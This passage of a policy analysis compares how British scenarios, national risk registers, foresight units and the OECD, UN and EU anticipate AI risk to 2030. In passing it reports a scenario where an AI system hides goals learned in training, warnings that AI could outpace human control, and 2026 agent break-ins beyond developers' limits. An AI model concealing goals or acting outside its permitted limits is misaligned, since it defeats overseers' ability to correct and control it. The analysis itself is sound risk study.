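- In Transformation Economy, AI is just as capable, but two American companies dominate the market and most firms use it to replace people. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. People spend less and profits flow abroad, so Britain's economy grows more slowly despite much higher productivity.
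- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work. The United States and China neglect safety as they race each other, and the leading system controls critical services while hiding goals it picked up in training. Growth matches the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels.

The most useful comparison is between the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. AI is equally capable and mostly secure in both, so the difference between a boom and mass unemployment comes from who owns the AI, how firms use it and whether states cooperate. Open Frontier shows that serious harm doesn't require fast progress. Its AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but it has the second-worst security score.

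Take-Off is harder to learn from because it combines the fastest progress with the worst security and an arms race. If a plan fails there, an official can't tell which of the three caused the failure. The combination is plausible, since the office expects safety measures to lag behind rapid progress. But a scenario with equally fast progress under good control would show how much of the danger comes from speed alone.

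### The evidence behind the trajectories

Annex A describes what AI can do in 2030 on each trajectory. If progress slows, AI completes software and security tasks that would take an experienced person days, but it remains weak at open-ended work and original ideas. If progress continues, it completes tasks that take a month or longer. If progress takes off, it can pursue goals over any length of time.

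The middle trajectory, "continued" progress, is slower than a simple extension of METR's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that AI completes half the time. That horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and would reach a working month in spring 2028 if it doubled every seven months. The 80 percent horizon was only 70 minutes and would reach a working month in spring 2030 at the same rate, so the middle trajectory fits the trend if AI has to be fairly reliable. The office cites METR's time horizons but says that its trajectories are not an extrapolation from any single test.

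The office's figures for the speed of past growth are inconsistent. Annex B gives a doubling time of about seven months, but the introduction gives the length of software tasks as about four minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling time of about three months. The office also expects leading clusters of AI chips to be up to 20 times as powerful by 2028, in line with a doubling every ten months. But a twentyfold increase at that rate would take 43 months, or until early 2030 if counted from the publication date.

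The office lists several possible limits to these trends. Developers may run out of public text written by people before 2030, although images, artificial data and simulated practice environments might replace it. Current models can't keep learning naturally from experience once they are in use, and retraining can make them forget what they had learned. They also improve most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, and those gains may not carry over to forming a hypothesis or designing an experiment. Taiwan makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, so a conflict there could interrupt the supply.

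In 2023, the Government Office for Science named four things that could make the current approach to AI falter: a shortage of compute, diminishing returns to larger models, a lack of good data, and slow adoption. In the 2026 set, progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn because of shortages of compute and data and the limits of current model designs. In Open Frontier, it slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts supplies.

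The experts the office consulted in 2023 gave it little help in choosing between the trajectories. Their predictions for the arrival of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) ranged from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it would never arrive. The office now advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, because people disagree about its definition and AI could transform society well before reaching it.

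### What Take-Off would require by 2029

Take-Off's most capable systems exist from 2029 onwards, about three years after the office published the scenario. On the evidence in the annexes, several things would have to happen first:

- AI would have to automate AI research, including work that a computer can't easily mark. If it couldn't produce original ideas, human decisions would become the slowest step.
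- Each improvement would have to speed up the next. AI also automates much of AI research when progress merely continues, but shortages of compute and data then bring diminishing returns.
- Developers would need enough chips, data centres and electricity, and would have to keep finding more efficient methods.
- AI would have to learn continuously while in use and make very few errors.

Meeting the first of these conditions would make some of the others easier to meet, because an AI that could do original research might also find a way to make models learn continuously, but it would take much longer to build a power station or a chip factory.

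For AI to cause mass unemployment, it would have to be capable and cost much less than employing people, firms would have to reorganise quickly, and Britain would need continued access to foreign models. A public backlash or a major programme to redistribute income could also change the outcome.

In the Take-Off scenario, people lose control of AI only if developers miss or dismiss signs that the leading system has hidden goals. The Government Office for Science notes that nobody can reliably make models act as their operators intend, and that investment in AI capabilities may be over 100 times investment in research on this problem.

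Automated AI research looks closer than it did when the office published the scenarios in June 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November about a letter from the AI Security Institute, which had helped to prepare the scenarios. The institute wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". It also believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

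### The case for and against leaving out probabilities

There are good reasons not to attach a probability to each scenario. If one were given a 60 percent chance, officials might plan for it and forget the others, even though the number would be largely guesswork. Probabilities that add up to 100 percent would also make little sense, because the office expects 2030 to contain elements of all five scenarios.

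But officials still have to judge probabilities, even if they don't write them down. Suppose a safeguard costs £100 million and would prevent £2 billion of damage, but only in Take-Off. On expected cost alone, it is worth buying if Take-Off has more than a 5 percent chance, so a minister who rejects it on those grounds is assuming the chance is no higher than that.

The office also hints at probabilities in its key findings. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI, which counts against the Open Frontier scenario. Such judgements would be more useful if the office estimated the chance of specific events, such as AI doing most of the research at a leading company by 2029. People could check those estimates later, and they wouldn't have to choose between overlapping scenarios.

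### A government that does nothing

The office wrote both sets of scenarios "policy off", meaning that the British government introduces no new AI policies in them. Officials need this baseline to see what a new policy would change.

The Government Office for Science conceded in its first set of scenarios that it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. If unemployment reached recession levels, as it does in the Transformation Economy scenario, ministers would almost certainly respond, and any earlier policy would have to work alongside their response. A policy can look better than it is when compared with complete inaction. A more realistic baseline would include the measures ministers have already announced and the emergency steps they would very likely take.

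The rule is also hard to follow. In Augmented Growth, the Five Eyes countries agree on shared safety standards. Britain is one of the five, so its government must have acted. AI also transforms public services in this scenario, which could hardly happen in Britain without government decisions.

The office had a rule that its 2023 scenarios would include no government action to deal with AI's risks. Most of the experts it consulted thought such action would be needed, so the office deliberately left out scenarios that were largely benign.

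The office calls its 2026 scenarios balanced, a claim that rests mainly on Augmented Growth. In that scenario, the economy booms, AI is secure and unemployment is stable, although many workers lose skills and struggle when their AI systems fail. Officials can now ask what Britain might lose by restricting AI too tightly. But if things can go this well without new British policies, the case for intervening depends partly on how unlikely this future is, and the office doesn't estimate its likelihood.

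### Why stop at 2030?

A fixed date makes the scenarios easier to compare, and 2030 is close enough to matter for current budgets. The office also describes outcomes instead of particular models, so the text doesn't become outdated whenever a company releases a new one.

However, part of the uncertainty is about timing. If AI capable of most remote work arrived in 2032, the world of 2030 might look like Slow Burn, and officials could relax two years before the disruption began. The office adds a short outlook to 2040 for each scenario, and in the one for Slow Burn it warns that slower progress could leave institutions unprepared for a sudden breakthrough. These outlooks are much less detailed than the scenarios.

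Many government decisions also have effects that last well beyond 2030. A student who begins a five-year medical degree in 2026 will qualify in 2031 and may work for 40 years. The health department has to decide now how many doctors to train, but the scenarios end before those students qualify.

The office could instead define scenarios by what AI can do, without tying them to a year. Officials would, for example, write a plan for AI that can complete a month-long project, and act on the plan once such systems appeared. Annex A partly allows this, because departments can use its capability descriptions separately from the rest of the scenarios.

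### Stress-testing one policy

The Government Office for Science also wants officials running a stress test to work out who gains or loses in each scenario and which changes would help in several of them. Suppose a department wants to fund 20,000 places a year on a course for office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The course would teach them to integrate AI into businesses and check its output.

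| Scenario | Jobs in 2030 | What happens to the course |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI replaces some junior staff, and other firms simply hire fewer people | Some places stay empty, while young people who never found a first job don't qualify |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional firms lay off staff, and cyberattacks are common | The places fill, but integration jobs are scarce and firms need security staff |
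| Augmented Growth | AI integration and oversight create many new jobs | Graduates find work easily, though employers might have paid for the training themselves |
| Transformation Economy | Half of displaced workers stay unemployed, and new jobs are mostly hands-on or face-to-face | The course is too small and prepares people for the wrong jobs, just as tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | Most people can no longer contribute much through mental work | Few of the jobs it prepares people for still exist |

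The course works well in only one of the five scenarios, and the exercise shows which parts of the design are fragile. The scenarios aren't equally likely, so the course's chance of success isn't necessarily 20 percent.

The department could open the course to people who have never had a job and add training for security, care or construction work. It could also tie the number of places to the number of layoffs. It might be able to make the first two changes itself, but the third would probably need the Treasury's agreement. Broadening the programme to protect against the other futures would make it cost more to run and might prepare people less well for the jobs in Augmented Growth.

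The department would then choose signs to watch for. If half the people laid off from office jobs were still out of work a year later, Britain would be moving towards Transformation Economy or Take-Off, and the department could shift money from AI courses to care and construction.

The office also recommends testing plans against shocks, such as a failed policy, a trend that stops or an unexpected event. If Britain suddenly lost access to American models, for example, companies would need people who could do the work without AI. In another exercise, called backcasting, officials start with the future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it.

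The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the 2026 scenarios to its own work. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, which it extended further into the future. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the results were credible. Using only these three scenarios let the department concentrate on how the health service would use advanced AI and how far it would depend on foreign suppliers. But without Slow Burn or Open Frontier, it couldn't test what would happen if hospitals cut staff because they expected AI that then arrived years late.

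## How do national risk assessments and foresight units treat AI?

Governments mostly treat AI as a long-term trend that makes other dangers worse, and they rarely score it. Britain, the United States, Canada, Finland and Singapore have set up bodies to study the distant future. Of these five, only Canada has published a ranking of AI against other dangers by likelihood and impact, and it comes from a survey.

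National risk assessments and the work of foresight units can be compared by how officials classify AI (as a risk of its own, as something that worsens other risks, or as a trend), what period they look at, how they rate AI, and who has to act.

### Britain's two lists

Britain's National Risk Register covers acute risks, events severe enough to need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. Officials describe a reasonable worst case for each event and place it on a grid with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. The 2025 edition has no separate entry for AI, although AI could make some listed events, such as cyberattacks, more likely.

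The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, also from 2025, covers 26 slower challenges that wear down the economy, national security or people's way of life. AI is one of them, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance and changes in the population. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science gathered evidence on each risk, held workshops on how it might develop, and mapped which risks were most likely to affect one another. They didn't score or rank the risks.

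The UK Government's risk assessment treats AI as a risk in its own right and as something that worsens other risks. Its AI entry concentrates on frontier models. In the short term, the government thinks AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust, and easily available models could help less skilled attackers. In the longer term, it is uncertain how AI will affect jobs and whether it will lead to an arms race between countries. The entry also links AI to five chronic risks, including fraud and organised crime, and two acute ones, cyberattacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

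The entry doesn't mention people losing control of AI, or AI speeding up its own development. The omission is strange because the entry cites the government's 2023 paper on frontier AI, which discussed what an AI system would have to do to threaten humanity's existence.

Its only figure for the pace of AI development is also doubtful. Citing a 2023 review, the UK Government writes that the computing resources used to train AI models double every three to four months. That would mean eight- to sixteenfold growth a year, whereas Epoch AI estimated four- to fivefold growth for frontier models. Over two years, computing resources would grow 64 to 256 times at the British rate, compared with 16 to 25 times at Epoch AI's.

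In its analysis of chronic risks, the UK Government assigns no duties or deadlines. It gives examples of bodies already working on the problem, such as the AI Security Institute and a laboratory for AI security research, but warns that these examples may not reflect current policy. It also invites businesses and other organisations to run an exercise in which they choose several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios that combine them, and follow the consequences for up to 20 years. In the example provided, AI-designed ransomware spreads while firms struggle to find enough security staff. Participants then decide what to change, keep doing or stop.

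### Why a likelihood-and-impact grid fits AI badly

A grid works well for floods because a flood has a beginning and an end, past floods are on record, and the chance of one changes fairly slowly. The UK Government argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes assessments based on probability less effective. AI is difficult to place on a grid for several separate reasons.

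One difficulty with placing AI on a risk grid is that it isn't a single event. Officials would have to choose a worst case, but a wave of fraud, an engineered virus and mass unemployment belong in different squares, so a single square for AI would describe none of them well.

Another problem is that if a risk grew exponentially, a rating based on its first few years would soon be badly out of date. Suppose the chance of some AI disaster is 0.1 percent this year and doubles every year. The disaster would start in the register's lowest likelihood band (below 0.2 percent) and reach the highest (above 25 percent) in the ninth year. The chance of at least one such disaster would be about 3 percent in the first five years and 71 percent in the next five. Nobody has shown that any AI risk grows like this, and growth in capability doesn't prove that it does.

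The bands can also hide AI's effect on other risks. If AI raised the chance of a serious cyberattack from 6 to 24 percent, officials who looked only at the grid would miss the increase, because both figures fall in the 5 to 25 percent band. They would notice a much smaller rise, from 4 to 6 percent, because it moves the attack up a band.

AI also brings benefits, which the grid leaves out. In a study for the US government, Willis and colleagues compare AI with five other hazards using net risk, which is what remains after subtracting the benefits of a risk's source and the effect of any precautions. Nobody loses anything useful if an asteroid misses the Earth, but restricting AI to prevent an attack could also delay a medicine.

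Like the 2030 scenarios, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* doesn't score risks, so ministers can't use it to choose between spending on AI security and on antibiotics. Officials could score specific events, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down hospitals, but they would still need to revise each score often.

The UK Government calls its analysis a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which could last until 2029. Something that doubles every seven months grows about 116-fold in four years. Officials could instead start the review when AI reaches a capability threshold, and legislators could do the same with new laws.

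### RAND's comparison of six hazards

RAND's 2024 study, which the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, looks 30 years ahead. Willis and colleagues summarise the six hazards roughly like this:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, and dependent on human decisions | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
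| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 percent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered germs |
| Climate change | Under 1 percent for warming above 4°C | Good for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades |
| Supervolcano | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, poor on when and where |
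| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | One impact in about 10 million years | Geological records and astronomical observations |

Over 30 years, these rates imply about a 0.2 percent chance of a supereruption and a 0.0003 percent chance of a large impact. The range for nuclear war is so wide that it is hardly more informative than "deeply uncertain".

The RAND study applies that term when analysts don't know, or can't agree on, how the causes interact, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three problems arise with AI. For example, people who agreed on the chance that AI would replace most workers could still disagree about whether that would be a catastrophe.

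Willis and colleagues focused the assessment on how each hazard could lead to harm, rather than on probabilities, so that officials could look for places to intervene. Evidence is sparse for several of the hazards, and they doubted that even a carefully structured survey of experts would help with a very new hazard. They also thought a single number would hide important differences between, for example, a volcano and a technology that people choose to build.

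They did report some expert surveys. In 2022, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect on humanity would be extremely bad. The median was also 5 percent in an identical 2016 survey, and 2 percent in a similar one in 2019. AI changed enormously between 2016 and 2022, so the unchanged median is a reason to doubt that these estimates closely follow the evidence.

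The study describes several ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear war. A badly designed system could launch a weapon by accident, which Willis and colleagues consider the least likely route. More plausibly, an AI system could wrongly report an incoming attack and lead a president to retaliate. A government might also trust AI's ability to find an enemy's missiles enough to risk striking first. Better sensors could help prevent the false alarm, but they wouldn't prevent such a first strike and might encourage it.

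Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other hazards. They separately consider human disempowerment, in which AI takes over and people no longer control what happens to them. They found "no compelling evidence" that this could occur within 30 years, and considered its likelihood over a century unknowable. They also found too little evidence that AI's effect on other hazards would lead to a global catastrophe within the assessment's period.

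According to the study, low confidence in one outcome doesn't imply high confidence in the opposite one, so this doesn't mean that AI is safe until 2054. A lack of evidence is much more reassuring for asteroids than for AI, because astronomers have spent decades looking for asteroids, while the most capable versions of AI don't exist yet.

Some of the assessment also quickly became outdated. In 2024, Willis and colleagues described scenarios of AI escaping human control as thought exercises without an empirical basis. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents fell far short of a takeover, but they are evidence of AI acting outside the limits its developers intended.

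The study lists possible measures for AI, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Under response and recovery, however, the entry for AI is "not applicable", because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. This seems too pessimistic. Stockpiles of food and medicine, which the same table suggests for nuclear war, would also help after an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. For supervolcanoes, the table even includes untested ideas such as tents in the stratosphere.

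Willis and colleagues recommend planning for a hazard once there is adequate evidence about it, which on its own could justify waiting indefinitely on AI. They also recommend adapting plans to uncertainty that research can't resolve, which is more useful for AI. RAND has since studied the remedies more closely. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 American experts on which measures would do most to prevent a catastrophe.

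### The end of America's twenty-year forecasts

American intelligence agencies used to look about 20 years ahead in a series called *Global Trends*. The series began in 1997, according to InsideOver's *Così l'intelligence americana sceglie di non leggere più il mondo*. A new edition normally appeared every four years, so that an incoming administration could use it for its security strategy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, says in *National Intelligence Council* that the aim was to prepare people for several possible futures, not to predict one.

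The 2025 edition never appeared because the director, Tulsi Gabbard, eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which produced the series, that year. In its *Fact Sheet*, ODNI accuses the group of pushing a partisan agenda and claims that its draft broke professional standards of analysis. Former officials instead told The New York Times that the draft's discussion of the threat of climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The draft is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge its quality.

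The fact sheet names no successor to the group. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to invest in solutions to near-term problems instead of long-term concepts that might never matter to the agencies. This may save money, but a government usually has to study a fast-growing technology before it knows whether the research will be relevant.

US intelligence agencies still produce a yearly threat assessment. The March 2026 edition, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, deals primarily with the year ahead. It is the first edition with a separate section on technological challenges, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*.

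In that section, ODNI (2026) describes AI mainly in terms of a contest for power. It calls China the most capable competitor and notes that Beijing aims to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030. It also discusses AI's use in choosing military targets and its potential in cyber operations and weapons design. In one sentence, ODNI calls it essential that "humans maintain control of the machines and how AI is used". In another, it warns that the risks of AI autonomy need careful engineering before armies and spy agencies deploy it widely. It does not rate likelihood or impact.

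The assessment looks further ahead for some threats. ODNI expects the number of missiles threatening the United States to rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but it offers no comparable projection for AI. The two American assessments cover roughly the next year and the next 30 years, and neither describes what AI might be able to do in, say, 2030.

### Canada's survey of disruptions

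Canada's foresight centre, Policy Horizons Canada, has come closest to placing AI on a grid of likelihood and impact. For its *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), about 500 officials, foresight experts and others rated 35 possible disruptions, including "Artificial intelligence runs wild". They scored each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and estimated how many years away it was.

| Measure | Result for "Artificial intelligence runs wild" |
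|---|---|
| Likelihood | 10th of 35 |
| Impact | Outside the top ten |
| Likelihood and impact combined | 6th of 35 |
| Average time until it could happen | Six years, or about 2030 |

AI can rank higher on the combined measure than on likelihood or impact alone because it scored fairly high on both, while many other disruptions scored high on only one. For example, world war ranked first for impact and people being unable to afford to live alone ranked third for likelihood, but neither made the combined top ten.

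Respondents rated a description much milder than the name, which suggests machines beyond human control. In it, AI develops quickly and is used everywhere, society can't keep up, and few people understand where and how it operates. This is close to the pacing problem. Much of it could come true without a disaster, which may explain why respondents considered it more notable for likelihood than for impact. The survey therefore didn't measure how likely Canadian officials thought a loss of control was.

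The average of six years also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed, since half could have answered two years and half ten. The longest answer available was "10+", so the average couldn't fully reflect a forecast of 40 years. All 35 averages fell between three and nine years.

Respondents expected two related disruptions sooner. They thought that within three years people would be unable to tell what is true, and that within four years cyberattacks would disable critical infrastructure. They ranked these first and fourth overall. As in the international surveys, some of the concern about AI probably went to these entries instead of the one that names AI.

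Policy Horizons Canada also asked which disruptions would make others more likely. It found that AI, cyberattacks, false information, overwhelmed emergency services, failing democracies and the power of billionaires were closely connected, and concluded that this made all six even more likely. That conclusion doesn't follow, because respondents may already have considered the connections when they rated likelihood, and the centre acknowledges that its links don't imply cause and effect. Its map of these connections is still useful for deciding which departments should plan together.

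Policy Horizons Canada gives officials questions to discuss, such as which disruptions fall within their responsibilities and who should prepare for them, but no department has to respond.

Canadian foresight has moved from ranking AI among other disruptions to examining how it might develop. The Privy Council Office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Inventory* (2023), originally for official use only, warned of unexpected leaps in capability that could lead to "moments of strategic surprise". It also described how people who deliberately use AI to do harm would compound its existing risks. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) offered policymakers ten insights and asked them to question their assumptions about how AI would develop. Its newest work, also titled *Foresight on AI* (2026), uses four scenarios to explore possible capabilities and longer-term risks.

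### Finland and Singapore

In Finland, politicians do part of this work. Parliament created the Committee for the Future, which has 17 members from across the parties, in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the future and the committee prepares parliament's reply, so ministers have to explain their long-term thinking to people who can question them about it.

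The committee also assesses new technologies. Its 2018 report *Societal Transformation 2018–2037*, by Risto Linturi and Osmo Kuusi, examines how 100 technologies, many of them based on AI, might change 20 areas of life, such as transport and health care. The report treats AI mostly as a source of change and opportunity. Its scores indicate how much each technology might matter, not how dangerous it is. The Ministry of the Interior prepares Finland's national risk assessment separately.

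Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures considers AI as one of many forces of change, and ministries and agencies decide how to respond to it. The government began foresight work in its defence ministry in the 1980s and founded the centre in 2009. The centre is now part of the Prime Minister's Office. It trains officials, studies trends and possible surprises, and reports to senior decision-makers.

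Singapore doesn't publish a scored risk register like Britain's. A small unit close to the prime minister can raise uncomfortable possibilities quickly and in private, which helps when a technology is changing fast. But outsiders can't check what the unit expected or whether anyone listened.

The American and Finnish cases also show how much a foresight body's survival depends on which institution it belongs to. Gabbard could close the Strategic Futures Group because it was part of her own office, whereas a Finnish minister who disliked the Committee for the Future's conclusions would have to persuade parliament to abolish it.

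### The pattern across countries

None of the five governments has published an official probability of an AI catastrophe. This is reasonable because the evidence is poor, but it also makes AI easy to overlook when officials compare risks to set budgets. The governments' time horizons also don't fit the speed of AI development very well. One year is too short to build new institutions, while 20 or 30 years extends far beyond any capability trend that researchers can measure. Canada's estimate of six years falls in between.

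These documents are weakest in assigning responsibility. Officials must write assessments, hold workshops and answer questions, but none of the documents commits a department to a specific action if AI reaches a given level of ability.

| Country and work | How it treats AI | Period | Rating | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, National Risk Register (2025) | No separate entry, though AI can worsen listed events | Two years for attacks, five for other events | Likelihood and impact, but not for AI itself | Government departments and emergency planners |
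| Britain, *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) | Long-term risk that worsens seven others | Short and longer term, with exercises up to 20 years | None | Nobody in particular |
| United States, RAND assessment (2024) | Mainly worsens other risks, with a separate discussion of disempowerment | 30 years | "Deeply uncertain" | Homeland Security and the emergency agency must coordinate the assessment |
| United States, Annual Threat Assessment (2026) | Technological contest, with some risks from autonomy | Mainly one year | None | Nobody in particular |
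| Canada, *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) | Disruption of its own, linked to others | About six years | 10th for likelihood, 6th combined | Departments decide for themselves |
| Finland, Committee for the Future (technology study, 2018) | Source of change and opportunity | 20 years | Importance of technologies, not danger | Government must report to parliament |
| Singapore, Centre for Strategic Futures (since 2009) | One of many forces of change | No fixed period | None published | Ministries and agencies |

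## How do the OECD, the EU and the UN anticipate AI risk?

The OECD writes scenarios, the United Nations has a panel of 40 experts who assess the evidence, and a separate group of scientists produces the *International AI Safety Report*. Unlike these bodies, the European Union can oblige governments to act, because it makes law. However, the arrival of ChatGPT seems to have influenced the EU's rules for the most capable AI models more than its own foresight did.

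### The OECD's priorities

The OECD has run an Expert Group on AI Futures since 2023. Members meet under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), they commented on a draft survey about AI's future benefits, risks and solutions, and later discussed the early results. At a later meeting, the OECD (2024) recounted that members had also described the futures they wanted and feared, and looked for actions that would lead towards the former and away from the latter.

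This work led to a 2024 report with ten priorities each for benefits, risks and policy. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* summarises the report, listing accelerated scientific breakthroughs first among the benefits, cyberattacks first among the risks and clearer liability rules first among the policies. The summary gives no scores, so readers can't tell how much more serious cyberattacks are than inequality, which is tenth.

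One of the ten risks the OECD identifies is the pacing problem, in which governments don't keep up with technological change. Yet none of its ten policy priorities is devoted to making governments faster. The OECD mentions regulatory capacity under the priority on concentrated power, and separately asks governments to invest more in foresight.

### Four trajectories to 2030

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) turned from AI's effects to its possible capabilities. To develop their scenarios, they reviewed research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine specialists. The Expert Group reviewed the scenarios, which draw on evidence available up to October 2025 and are not assigned probabilities.

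They describe AI partly by its 50 percent time horizon and partly by scores from 1 to 5 for nine abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. A 5 is roughly human level. The OECD gave the best systems of late 2024 a 2 or a 3 for every ability.

| Trajectory | Length of software task by mid-2030 | Assumption | Scores | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | 4 hours | The 2025 length doubles once | 2 to 3 | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
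| Progress slows | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 to 4 | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | 24 days | Doubling continues at its current rate | 3 to 4 | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | More than a month | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster | 4 to 5 | Falling cost of DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The days in this table appear to be 24 hours long. Eight doublings from about two and a quarter hours give 576 hours, which is 24 full days but more than 14 working weeks.

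AI progress could stall if current methods reach their limits. Larger models may bring smaller gains than developers expected, and training models to reason may not help much outside mathematics and programming. AI research has also stalled before, in periods known as "winters". However, five years without an important new idea would be unusual compared with the recent past, and larger models could still bring some progress even if the gains are disappointing.

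Cost could slow the growth of AI. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, and investors may not keep paying for that. AI-written text is also spreading across the web and could degrade the data used to train future models. But the five American companies that spend most on data centres and similar assets were expected to invest $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. They presumably expect more computation to pay off, though some of it will serve existing customers.

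Continued progress looks physically possible. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, though electricity would probably become a constraint around then. It is less clear that the extra computation would enable AI to keep learning after release, notice its own mistakes or solve unfamiliar problems.

Acceleration depends largely on AI speeding up AI research, and the earlier evidence on this was mixed. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, AI assistants helped programmers complete 26 percent more tasks in the same time. In another trial, they slowed experienced developers by about 20 percent, although the developers believed they had worked faster. METR's later findings at Anthropic are much stronger evidence for acceleration, but they come from one company.

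The OECD's figures for the stall scenario were out of date almost immediately. METR's newer set of tasks gives somewhat longer time horizons than the set the OECD used, so the four hours in the scenario would be equivalent to about seven. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the OECD published the scenarios. A government that used the published figures would therefore be planning for weaker AI than already existed. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it might continue rapidly until 2027 and then stop.

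In interviews, the specialists mostly expected AI's abilities in 2030 to match the "slows" or "continues" scenarios. They had little confidence in these predictions, and all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The fastest scenario includes a variant in which AI surpasses the most capable people at most or all tasks, so the scenarios rule out very little. Britain's Government Office for Science published its own scenarios four months later and did not include one in which progress stalls completely.

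The OECD presents *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* as a baseline for analysing AI's potential impacts. It is a working paper, and readers are told not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

### The *International AI Safety Report*

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* drew on the OECD's trajectories for its assessment, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

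The safety report began at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. Over 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. They assess existing research and don't recommend particular policies.

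In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues considered three paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or level off, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. They gave a range because past trends can't show whether these bottlenecks and feedback loops will appear.

A single forecast could mislead even if it were a fair average. Suppose half the experts expected AI to stay at four-hour tasks and the other half expected it to reach four-month projects. Their average would be about two months, which none of them expected, and a government that planned for it would be wrong whichever half was right. The range avoids this mistake, but it is so wide that almost any outcome would fit.

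The bodies' agreement on this range is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people helped several of them reach it. Bengio chairs the safety report, co-chairs the UN's panel and was one of the nine specialists the OECD interviewed. Hobbs and colleagues thank the safety report's writing team for its input, and the UN's panel supports several of its main claims by citing the safety report.

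Bengio's team found that one report a year was too slow, so it published two short updates, one in October and one in November 2025, between the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

### Does EU foresight reach EU law?

The European Commission began publishing strategic foresight reports in 2020. They cover the EU's resilience as a whole, and AI is one of many technologies they discuss. In 2022, for example, the Commission examined how digital technologies could help or hinder the move to a low-carbon economy. Its 2025 report, *Resilience 2.0*, treats rapid technological change as a pressure alongside conflict, climate change and an ageing population.

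The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, does horizon scanning and also studies AI in depth. Its *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025) covers developments such as AI agents, and their effects on the economy and society. The centre also does technical work for the EU's AI Act, such as comparing the Act's requirements with existing technical standards. That comparison helps to apply the Act but doesn't anticipate what the law should cover.

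Since 2021, the European Commission's guidance on drafting laws has encouraged officials to use foresight when they assess a proposal's likely effects. Foresight can therefore influence legislation, but it is hard to prove that any particular clause resulted from it.

The EU's AI Act shows little sign that foresight work shaped its treatment of general-purpose models. When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 was already ten months old and could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Yet the proposal regulated AI mainly by its intended use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The duties that now apply to these models largely came out of negotiations in 2023, after ChatGPT's worldwide success.

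The final Act is easier to keep up to date. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. By the World Economic Forum's figures, Google had used nine times that amount for Gemini Ultra by early 2024. If the largest training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, they would be roughly 600 to 1,100 times the threshold three years later. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. It must also consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models.

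These powers are the clearest sign of anticipation in the Act, though they can't be traced to a particular foresight report. The OECD's influence is easier to see, because the Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

### From the Pact for the Future to a scientific panel

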